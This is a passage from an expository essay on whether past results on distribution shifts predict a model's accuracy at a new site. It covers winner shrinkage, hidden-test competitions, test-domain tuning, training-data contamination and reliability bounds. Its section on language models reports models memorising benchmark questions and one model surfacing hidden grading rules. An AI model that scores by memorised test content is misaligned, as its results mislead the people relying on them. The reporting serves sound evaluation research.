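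The size of a subset on which better models tend to do worse doesn't show how many patients they do worse for. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data, but the correlations don't establish that. Adding pictures that every model gets right to a subset doesn't change how the models rank on it, so the rank correlation stays the same however many of these pictures it contains. A subset can even include pictures on which better models do better, if others outweigh them. The group of patients for whom better models do worse could therefore be much smaller than 75%. A correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the better models lose.

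Whether the agency should worry depends on how often a new site would look like one of these subsets. The random comparisons show that a random sample of pictures from L46 would almost never do so, but new sites are not random samples of old ones. A camera on a track that animals use mainly at night would supply far more infrared pictures than L46 does, and a clinic for lung disease would see far more pleural conditions than a general hospital. In the invented example of daylight and night pictures, the stronger model loses its lead once more than half of the pictures show animals at night or half-hidden. Jeon and colleagues found that the mix of species at a fixed camera can also change a lot from month to month, although this need not bring more misleading pictures.

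The pattern may also depend on how the models learned the task. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, without training them further on any of the familiar datasets. On the selected subsets, the models' accuracy still rose with their accuracy on the familiar data, with correlations of at least 0.62. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both sets of pictures may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their original training data.

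No one yet has a good estimate of how often a cue that worked at the old sites reverses at a new one. Teney and colleagues looked for datasets where a trade-off might occur, and OODSelect searches for the worst subset it can find. Neither samples new sites the way an organisation encounters them, so neither can give the agency the frequency it needs.

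## How selection and prior exposure inflate a record

A model's record can overstate its ability even if the model doesn't rely on misleading cues. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which a test score estimates how a model will do on further data of the same kind, including that the test data are independent of the model. People break this condition when they choose a model because it scored well on the test data. They also break it when they train the model on those data, which can easily happen by accident when the training set is a large part of the web.

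### Why the best past result shrinks

Suppose the conservation agency tries 20 classifiers at one new site and keeps the best. Each classifier's lead over the average candidate has two parts:

lead = θ + ε

Here θ is the part of a classifier's advantage that is the same on every shift, and ε is the part specific to that classifier at that site. If a site is equally hard for every classifier, its difficulty affects neither term. Across classifiers, θ has standard deviation τ and ε has standard deviation σ.

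Averaging a classifier's leads over m independent shifts keeps θ and divides the variance of ε by m, so the average lead has a variance of τ² + σ²/m. Its covariance with θ is τ², because θ and ε are unrelated. The best straight-line forecast of θ multiplies the average lead by the covariance divided by the variance:

τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

This is the shrinkage factor. It also gives the forecast for the next shift, where the new ε is zero on average. Regression to the mean is the expected fall from the old lead to the new one.

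With τ = 1 and σ = 2 points, the factor after one shift is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so a 4-point lead predicts a lead of 0.8 points on the next shift. After three shifts, which is all the agency has, an average lead of 4 points predicts a lead of 1.7 points. After ten shifts, the same average lead predicts about 2.9 points.

The agency should expect its winner to lead by about 4 points. If both parts follow normal distributions, the best of 20 classifiers at a single site leads the average by about 4.2 points, of which about 0.8 will last. Even if all 20 had equal ability, the best would lead by about 3.7 points. Trying 200 classifiers raises the winner's expected lead to 6.1 points but the lasting part only to 1.2. The shrinkage factor doesn't depend on how many classifiers the agency tried, so an agency that knows τ and σ and shrinks the lead needs no further correction for choosing the best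 of many.

In practice, estimating τ and σ requires results from several models on several shifts. The ratio τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the correlation between the models' leads on two shifts, which is 0.2 in this example. If that correlation is zero, even a large past lead does not predict a lead on the next shift.

The shifts also have to be independent. Suppose the agency tests at ten sites in one valley, and half the variance of ε is common to all ten. A 4-point lead there predicts a lead of only 1.25 points at a site elsewhere, instead of 2.9.

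The part of a record that shrinks often reflects more than luck with particular test pictures. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared twelve networks that had learned their features from ImageNet pictures without labels. One called DINO came first on ImageNet with 75.1%, 0.1 points ahead of the runner-up and 3.8 points above the average of the twelve. On ImageNet-V2, it was still first, 3.6 points above average. But it came seventh on artistic renditions and eighth on sketches, slightly below average on both. MoCo, third on ImageNet, won both tests by about four points.

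DINO's 3.8-point advantage over the average was measured on 50,000 pictures, so it is unlikely to be sampling error, and it recurred on new photographs. But it didn't carry over to drawings, so for anyone interested in drawings it still belongs in ε. Testing on more pictures of the same kind would not reduce this part of ε, because only results from other kinds of picture can.

### A competition with a hidden test

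Competitions with a public leaderboard and a hidden final test directly test how much of a team's lead survives on the hidden test. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes one such competition, which had 149 registered teams. The teams built agents for industrial maintenance, all using the same language model. They could change how the agent drew up its plan in the planning track and how it carried out a fixed plan in the execution track.

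The public leaderboard scored entries on 11 tasks, and each team could submit up to 50 times. The organisers then took each team's best public entry in each track and ran it on 11 hidden tasks, which involved types of equipment that weren't in the public tasks.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with a hidden score | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score (%) | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Mean hidden score (%) | 42.7 | 53.2 |
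| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the public leader fell from 72.73% to 45.45% (from eight of 11 tasks to five), while two teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64% (from five to seven). If an agent succeeds on 55% of such tasks in the long run, its score on any 11 of them has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce swings of this size.

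The retrospective concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel et al.) treats the result as "suggestive only", which is a fairer reading of results from 13 teams.

In the planning track, scores were 11.3 points lower on average on the hidden tasks, though the ranking changed fairly little. Taking each team's best entry probably inflated the public scores, and the hidden tasks may also have been harder. The organisers chose the execution entries in the same way, and those lost only 1.4 points, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole drop in planning. The public scores were also too coarse to separate the best planners. Four teams tied for first at 72.73%, and two entries with that score got 63.64% and 54.55% on the hidden tasks.

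### Choosing a model by looking at the test domain

Researchers can also inflate a record before they publish it, through how they choose a training method's settings, such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 combinations of settings for each method in DomainBed and compared three ways of choosing among them: by accuracy on images held back from the training domains, on training domains left out in turn, and on images from the test domain itself. A user deploying a model at a site with no labelled data can't use the third way.

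The table gives the resulting accuracy on the test domains, in per cent, for standard training and for invariant risk minimization (IRM).

| Basis for choosing settings | Standard, all seven datasets | Standard, camera traps | Standard, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from training domains | 67.0 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8 | 46.2 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
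| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats standard training by 11.7 points when researchers choose settings using the test domain, but trails it by 0.2 points when they use only held-out training images. Researchers who use the test domain without disclosing it could therefore report a large improvement that no user would see. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

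The camera-trap column matters most for the agency. Using images from the test location to choose settings raised accuracy there by 5.5 points. The researchers measured accuracy on separate images from that location, so the gain came from settings that suited the location, not from fitting particular pictures. Those settings might not suit the next location, and a record that includes the 5.5 points would then overstate the accuracy to expect there.

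The middle row tests choosing by track record, since it uses the settings that did best on domains left out of training. This did worse than choosing by accuracy on familiar domains. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, where leaving out one of the two training domains leaves only one to learn from. Averaged over the other six datasets, choosing by track record scores 68.7% and choosing by accuracy on familiar domains scores 69.5%.

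This seems to conflict with Wenzel and colleagues, who found that accuracy on other unfamiliar domains best predicted accuracy on a new one. But they predicted the results of the same trained networks they had tested. In DomainBed, the researchers tested networks on the left-out domains, then used the chosen settings to train a new network on more data.

### When the new domain was not new

A track record is good evidence about unfamiliar data only if the earlier data were unfamiliar too. Suppose the agency's classifier is built on a model trained on photographs from the web, and photographs from sites 1 to 3 were already online. Those photographs may have been in the training data, so good results at those sites would be weak evidence about site 4, where the camera was only just installed.

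The best-studied case is CLIP's success on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects. These are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but common on the web, where CLIP's training pictures come from. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), researchers tried to remove this advantage by deleting the training pictures that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's own pictures do. They then trained CLIP on what remained. Its accuracy did not fall significantly, so near-copies of the test pictures could not explain its success.

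But deleting near-copies of particular sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of a training set pruned this way, around 11 million pictures, still consisted of renditions. To remove the whole domain, they labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural pictures from renditions, and applied those classifiers to about 200 million pictures. This left 57 million natural pictures with very few renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on others of the same size.

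| Training set of 57 million pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million natural pictures swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of web pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when trained without them as when trained on a random sample. The loss was about as large for training sets of 4 million pictures as for 57 million, so the researchers expect the same at larger scales. Its 17.8% accuracy without them was still far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so CLIP learned something from photographs that helped with drawings. CLIP trained without renditions also kept its effective robustness on ObjectNet and other unusual collections of photographs. Exposure to renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's record on renditions, but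 not its record on new photographs.

Similar training pictures don't guarantee success either. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, searched 400 million web pictures for the closest match to each test picture in five DomainBed datasets. Closeness of match predicted accuracy only weakly. The strength of CLIP's association between the picture and the name of its correct class, measured before any fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better.

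They split the test pictures by this score. CLIPood, a method for fine-tuning CLIP, reached 84.7% accuracy on the pictures with strong associations and 57.1% on those with weak ones. Part of this gap reflects difficulty, because accuracy also dropped, from 91.0% to 75.8%, for a model trained on every domain, including the test domain. That leaves about 12 points of the 28-point gap attributable to unfamiliarity. On the camera-trap pictures with weak associations, CLIPood scored 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for the model that had trained on the test location.

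The split is partly circular because the pictures with weak associations are the ones CLIP already did poorly on. It is therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning on other domains adds little than of what CLIP's training data contained.

Another approach is to make pictures that the web is unlikely to contain. The corruptions in ImageNet-C were new to networks trained on clean photographs, but blurred and noisy pictures are common online. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 models and found that recent ones with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new distortions. One large web-trained network correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted pictures, but only 24.6% of those covered with stickers and 45.2% of the mosaics.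 Fine-tuning on the distortions raised the last two figures to 67.4% and 80.6%, so the distorted pictures still contained much of the information the network needed.

ImageNet-C had therefore become a poor guide to which web-trained model would cope best with something new. The researchers made the strongest distortions so hard that either people or a standard network could only guess, which partly explains the low scores. The comparison with people is more informative. On distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, which means much of their robustness was real.

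### Language models on old and new tests

A language model's training data may include the test questions and their answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect on scores by planting up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test in models' training text. Scores rose with the number of copies, and training on additional fresh text reduced the gain. The models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model.

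Outsiders can't run this experiment on commercial models, so they compare results on old and new questions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's performance on medium and hard contest problems published after its training data ended. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to eight points on GSM1k, a new test built to match an older one.

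Newer models show signs of exposure too. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess hidden parts of test questions. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks, as one would expect if they had trained on some of those benchmarks.

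*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how two recent models scored on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign of overfitting to the original tasks. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the comparison includes no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals. Kimi still scored higher than DeepSeek on the changed tasks, although its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

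Kimi K3.1 Pro's output provides more direct evidence. One task in a different benchmark asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden grading tests. An automatic judge found hidden rules of this kind in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi K3.

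The same paper tests four base models, which are language models not yet trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the answers. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong.

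| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but it may not be the weakest of the four. The new score gives no credit for reproduced questions that the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, surely far below its real programming ability. If its true average is between 68.6 and 85.2, it could belong anywhere in the ranking.

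*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that exposure does not necessarily change a ranking. If every model gains by about the same amount, scores become too high but the order stays the same. Rankings can be distorted when exposure is unequal, as it is among these four base models. A buyer who compares only published averages cannot tell which situation applies.

### A test on unfamiliar work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real paid freelance projects, which are unlike the tasks in most benchmarks, and counted how often judges found the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

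Earlier benchmark results could not have predicted the 2.5%, because the index had no previous scores to calibrate a forecast. Leading models already scored far higher on most established benchmarks, so anyone who expected them to do equally well on the index would have been much too optimistic.

By November 2026, a forecaster had the index's own history, but would probably have been too pessimistic. Extending a straight line from 2.5% in October 2025 through 21% for Opus 5.5, whose system card dates from September 2026, gives about 24% in November, or about 28% on the probit scale. Both forecasts are well short of the actual 41.3%, though two points are a poor basis for a trend, and the 21% only appeared alongside the 41.3%.

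The ranking was easier to foresee than the size of the lead. Anthropic had introduced an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, and as the leader on nearly all the benchmarks tested. A reader could have correctly predicted from this that its successor would also lead on freelance work, but not that the lead would be 20 points.

The index may also have become a weaker test of unfamiliar work over those thirteen months. Developers knew about it and could have trained agents on similar freelance projects without using any of the index's own. It is unclear how much of the rise this explains, if any. One way to find out would be to commission new projects of kinds the index does not cover and compare Fable 5.2's results on them with its 41.3%.

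## What statistics lets us infer from a series of past shifts

Suppose the conservation agency finalized its classifier before testing it, did not choose it for its results at sites 1 to 3, and knows that no photographs from those sites were in the training data. What it can infer about site 4 from its results then depends mainly on how many sites it tested, and much less on how many photographs it labelled at each.

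### One shift is one observation

Suppose the classifier's true accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 5 points. At an accuracy of 80%, the result on a single photograph, right or wrong, has a standard deviation of 40 points. If the agency labels n photographs at each of k sites, the variance of its average accuracy is

(5² + 40²/n) / k

With 400 photographs at each of three sites, the standard error is 3.1 points. Labelling a hundred times as many photographs at the same sites would reduce it only to 2.9, while spreading the original 1,200 photographs over twelve sites would reduce it to 1.8.

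*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) describes a setting that justifies counting in this way. A common source generates each domain independently, and each domain then generates its own examples. In the paper's main application, each patient is a domain and the examples are blood cells. The paper bounds the gap between a model's average loss on N past domains and its expected loss on a new domain from the same source. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows. The rest shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many domains, no matter how many examples each one has.

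The same reasoning applies to tests of agents. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that language-model agents pose, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. It estimates the uncertainty in its results by drawing 76 tasks at random with replacement, including every case from each task drawn, and repeating this 5,000 times. Drawing individual cases instead would have treated several versions of one task as separate evidence, and the intervals would probably have been too narrow.

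### Exchangeable domains

Many results assume only that domains are exchangeable, which is weaker than assuming they are independent draws from a common source. Exchangeability means that the order of the domains carries no information, so the next one is as likely to be unusual as any past one. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) assumes exchangeable domains but allows the examples within a domain to depend on each other in any way. This suits camera traps, which often take several pictures of the same animal in a row.

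Exchangeability fails if the agency started with the sites easiest to reach, or if the wildlife is changing from year to year. It also fails if the agency trained the classifier on the earlier sites, because the classifier then has an advantage there that it won't have at site 4.

In the example with coyotes and bobcats, whether the sites are exchangeable depends on how the agency came to site 4. Suppose the agency picked all four sites at random from a region where the two species have swapped habitats at a quarter of the sites. Then the sites are exchangeable, and the agency was unlucky. If the agency instead moved to a new region for site 4, where the species live in different habitats than before, the sites are not exchangeable. The first three results look the same in both cases, so the agency has to judge from what else it knows about the sites.

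### Passes without a failure

Suppose the agency decides in advance that the classifier passes at a site if its accuracy there is at least 75%. Let p be the chance that it fails at a randomly drawn site. The chance of k passes in a row is then (1 − p)^k. A large p makes a long run of passes unlikely, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^k = 0.05

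p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The table gives this limit for several values of k, along with the corresponding limit if the classifier failed once.

| Shifts tested | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

The 95% upper confidence limit on a classifier's probability of failing at a shift falls below 5% after 59 shifts with no failures, or after 93 shifts with one failure. After k shifts with no failures, the limit is about 3/k when k is large.

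The 63% for the agency's three sites is the highest failure rate that three passes can't rule out at the usual level of confidence, not an estimate of how often the classifier fails. For a single best guess, the agency could use a formula from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). If every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of passing next time after n passes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of failing at the next site is then one in five after three passes and one in 22 after twenty. The starting assumption affects these figures a great deal when n is small.

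Counting failures also reveals when errors are concentrated in some domains, which an average hides. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that a model with an average error of 25% could be perfect on three quarters of domains and wrong every time on the rest.

The limits in the table apply to one classifier that the agency fixed beforehand. If it has 20 candidates and keeps one that passes everywhere, a bad candidate has more chances to slip through. Suppose the agency wants at most a 5% chance that any candidate that fails at 5% or more of sites passes every test. In the worst case all 20 are that bad, so it needs

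20 × 0.95^k ≤ 0.05

which takes 117 sites instead of 59.

A learning algorithm chooses among far more candidates than that, often infinitely many. Dwork, Hu and Shao therefore measure how flexible the candidates are with the domain shattering dimension. A group of domains is shattered if, for every way of labelling its domains as successes or failures, some candidate succeeds on the ones labelled successes and fails on the rest, with a margin between the two. The dimension is the size of the largest such group. When it is high, a model can fit every past domain and still fail on many others. The number of domains an algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, which can be as low as 1 when all the domains are similar.

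### The chance that the next shift is the worst yet

Exchangeability also lets us make a forecast without setting a pass mark. If there are no ties, the k past accuracies and the next one are all equally likely to be the lowest, so the next one has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the lowest yet. For the agency, with three past sites, that chance is one in four. The agency would need 19 past sites to bring it down to 5%.

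Suppose the agency draws k sites independently and sets the pass mark at its worst result. On average over many such series, the share of all sites that fall below that mark is 1/(k + 1). The 95% upper limit on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), the same as the bound for passes without a failure. With five sites, the average is 17% and the limit is 45%.

The argument doesn't indicate how much worse the next result might be. Duchi and colleagues use ranks to set a margin of error for individual predictions. In one of their methods for predicting a quantity, they proceed as follows:

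1. Fit a model on some of the past domains and set the others aside.
2. For each domain set aside, find the margin around the model's predictions that covers 90% of the true values.
3. Sort these margins and choose one near the top of the list.

If researchers set aside 19 domains and use the largest margin among them, that margin has at least a 95% chance of covering at least 90% of the values in the next domain. With fewer than 19 domains, no finite margin can guarantee this without further assumptions. In tests on brain-chemistry measurements and species classification, the guaranteed ranges were sometimes wider than necessary, and a little information from the new domain helped narrow them.

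When real domains are scarce, simulation can supply more. *Manifold meta-learning for reduced-complexity neural system identification* (2025) applies the same argument to models of dynamical systems, treating each dataset as one observation, and notes that the datasets can often come from a simulator. A long record is then easy to generate, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of dataset that the simulator produces.

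### A range for the next accuracy

A stronger assumption gives a range for the next accuracy from far fewer domains. Suppose a classifier scored 84%, 81%, 86%, 79% and 85% at five sites. The mean is 83%. The deviations from it are 1, −2, 3, −4 and 2 points, and their squares add up to 34, so the standard deviation s is √(34/4), or 2.9 points. If accuracies across sites follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next site is

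mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

83 ± 2.78 × 2.92 × 1.10 = 83 ± 8.9

or about 74% to 92%. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for having estimated s from only five results.

People often report the confidence interval for the mean instead:

mean ± t × s / √k = 83 ± 3.6

or about 79% to 87%. This interval describes the classifier's average accuracy over all such sites. An accuracy of 76% at the next site would be well outside it and yet quite unsurprising. More sites make the difference larger. With 20 sites and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the mean would shrink to between 82% and 84%, while the prediction interval would still run from 77% to 89%. However many sites the agency adds, the prediction interval can't become narrower than the real variation between them.

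The calculation also assumes that sampling error within each site is negligible. If each score came from only 400 photographs, that error would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points and account for roughly 40% of the variance between the five scores. The interval would then forecast the score on another 400 photographs, and the range for the site's true accuracy would be somewhat narrower.

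The assumption of a normal distribution is harder to defend. Without it, exchangeability alone implies only a 67% (4/6) probability that the next score will fall between the lowest and highest so far, here 79% and 86%. Raising that probability to 95% would take 39 sites. The t-interval reaches 95% with five because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution even outside the observed range. If the classifier failed badly at one site in ten, there would be a 59% chance that none of the first five sites showed such a failure, and the interval would then not account for these failures.

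In the earlier invented figures, the prediction interval from Model A's first three sites is 73% to 88%, even though t is as high as 4.3 with three results. Model A scored 56% at site 4, below that interval.

### Shifts that resemble each other

The ten sites in one valley from the earlier example share its vegetation and weather, so their results are partly repeats of each other. Let ρ be the correlation between the results at any two of them, measured against all the places where the agency might use the classifier. For estimating the average accuracy over all those places, the k results are worth only as many independent ones as

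k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the ten sites are worth 1.8, and no number of sites in that valley could be worth more than two.

The rank argument still holds for an eleventh site in the same valley, because all eleven sites are exchangeable. It fails for a site elsewhere, because that site doesn't share what the ten have in common.

Correlation can matter even more for a run of passes. Suppose a classifier fails at every site in 30% of valleys and passes at every site in the others. Its chance of passing at all ten sites is 70% if they are in the same valley, but only about 3% if they are in ten different valleys.

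*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines how a series of failure-free tests affects confidence in software. After many tests, assuming independence can produce the highest confidence compatible with what the assessor believed beforehand. Without that assumption, further successes can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is low enough. For example, a program that fails 1% of independent tests has a 0.004% chance of passing a thousand in a row. A program that either passes every test in a given setting or fails every one, and fails in 30% of settings, has a 70% chance. A thousand passes in one setting are therefore much stronger evidence for the second program than for the first.

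Failure-free tests can't undermine confidence in a program that may have no faults, because a fault-free program passes every test whether or not the tests are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor that an assessor is 70% sure contains no faults.

### What remains without exchangeability

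If the next domain does not belong with the past ones, a guarantee has to come from some other assumption about how they are related. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study when a classifier trained on one domain will work on another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, sets out a bound from this line of work. For a given classifier h, it comes down to

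error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + E_old|f_old − f_new| + d(P_old, P_new)

Here f_old and f_new give the correct answers in the two domains, so the middle term is the share of old inputs whose correct answer differs between the domains. The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the same set of inputs. The bound holds because switching from the old answers to the new ones adds at most the middle term to the error, and then switching from the old inputs to the new ones adds at most the last term.

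In the coyote example, the background indicated the right species in 85% of pictures at site 3 and 10% at site 4. If the sites differ in no other way, the distance between them is 0.75. The correct answer for any picture is the same at both sites, so the middle term is zero. The background classifier was wrong on 15% of pictures at site 3, so its bound for site 4 is 15% + 75% = 90%, which equals its actual error there. The shape classifier's bound is 95%, but its actual error was 20%. The bound is correct for both classifiers, but the agency can't use it as a reason to prefer the one that works.

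With real photographs, the distance would usually be close to 1 because no background at a new site exactly matches an old one, and a distance that large would make the bound useless. Ben-David and colleagues use a weaker measure that counts only the differences that classifiers of a given type can detect. The agency could estimate this measure from unlabelled photographs, but it can't learn from them whether the correct answers have changed.

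In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Lu and colleagues examined three assumptions that might make it possible to learn from labelled data in an old domain and unlabelled data in a new one: that the inputs in the two domains are similar, that some available classifier does well on both, and that the right answer for any given input stays the same (covariate shift). They proved that without either of the first two, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee that learning will succeed, so knowing that a shift is a pure covariate shift is not enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner add that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

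These are worst-case results, and most real shifts are surely less severe. But the results show that no general method can use a good record to guarantee good performance on the next domain without an assumption about that domain.

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) make no assumption about how domains are related. They want to use data from large hospitals to build diagnostic tools for rural populations that have no data. If all the observed domains are identical and the next one is very different, the data provide little reason to expect success. The paper therefore requires only that the learner do about as well on the new domain as the worst of the models whose error was within a chosen limit on every past domain.

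In the coyote example with an error limit of 20%, the shape classifier and the background classifier both stay within the limit at sites 1 to 3. The worst classifier that does so is wrong on 90% of the pictures at site 4, so the guarantee is only that the error there will be at most 90%. On this account, a record is useful because it rules out models, and a long series of similar sites may rule out no more models than the first of those sites did.

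### Failure-free operation in safety engineering

Safety engineers faced a similar problem with software long before machine learning became common. Regulations for airliners require some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

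They ask what an engineer can conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the engineer has no prior beliefs about that rate, the chance of at least t more hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To have even odds of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. If the agency counts sites instead of hours, the chance of a pass at the next site after k passes is k/(k + 1), which is one minus the 1/(k + 1) from the rank argument.

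Littlewood and Strigini also consider arguments from the past success of similar products, and find two sources of error. The past cases may not represent their population, and the new case may not belong to that population. A longer record reduces only the first error. They add that engineers can't predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because no one knows how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. A bridge that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one, but software fails on particular combinations of events that needn't be extreme.

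Self-driving cars pose the same difficulty. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that it would take 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe. This is the same bound as for passes without a failure, applied to miles instead of sites. Strigini notes that 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that the test miles are drawn independently from the miles the cars will later drive, so test cars that stay in a few cities provide less evidence than their mileage suggests.

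Bishop and colleagues ask a smaller question, which is how likely a system is to get through a limited future period without a mishap. Their simplest method starts with a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous faults and so can never cause a mishap by design. It makes no other assumption about the failure rate and takes the most pessimistic case. Let r be the length of the future period divided by the length of the past one, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past period. The chance of no mishap in the future period is then

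(P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + r)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

at the value of x that makes it smallest. With P = 0.9 and r = 5, the worst value of x is about 0.69 and the result is 94%. The faulty system that does most damage to the forecast is good enough to have probably survived so far, but too poor to last much longer.

The table gives the prior probability that the assessor needs for various levels of confidence in the future period.

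| Future period, as a multiple of the past one | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The first row applies to a user who has seen five passes and wants to predict the sixth result. To be 95% confident that it will be a pass, the user must have believed beforehand that there was an even chance the classifier would never fail at any such site. When the future period is much longer than the past one, the user's confidence depends almost entirely on that prior belief.

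The periods are measured by how much the fleet operates rather than by calendar time. If r = 5 and the fleet stays the same size, one year without a mishap supports confidence about the next five years. If the fleet started that year with no cars and adds them at a constant rate throughout, the same record supports confidence about only the next 1.45 years, because the growing fleet reaches five times its past operation sooner.

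The method's weak point is its prior confidence that the system is free of faults. Bishop and colleagues accept that complex systems based on machine learning are unlikely to be fault-free. They suggest relying instead on confidence that the failure rate is below some very low level, which gives almost the same answers over short periods. Evidence for that confidence has to come from outside the operating record, such as from design reviews and simulation, and it can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. The basic method also cannot handle a mishap, because a single one proves that the system was not free of faults and confidence collapses.

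### When the system or its surroundings change

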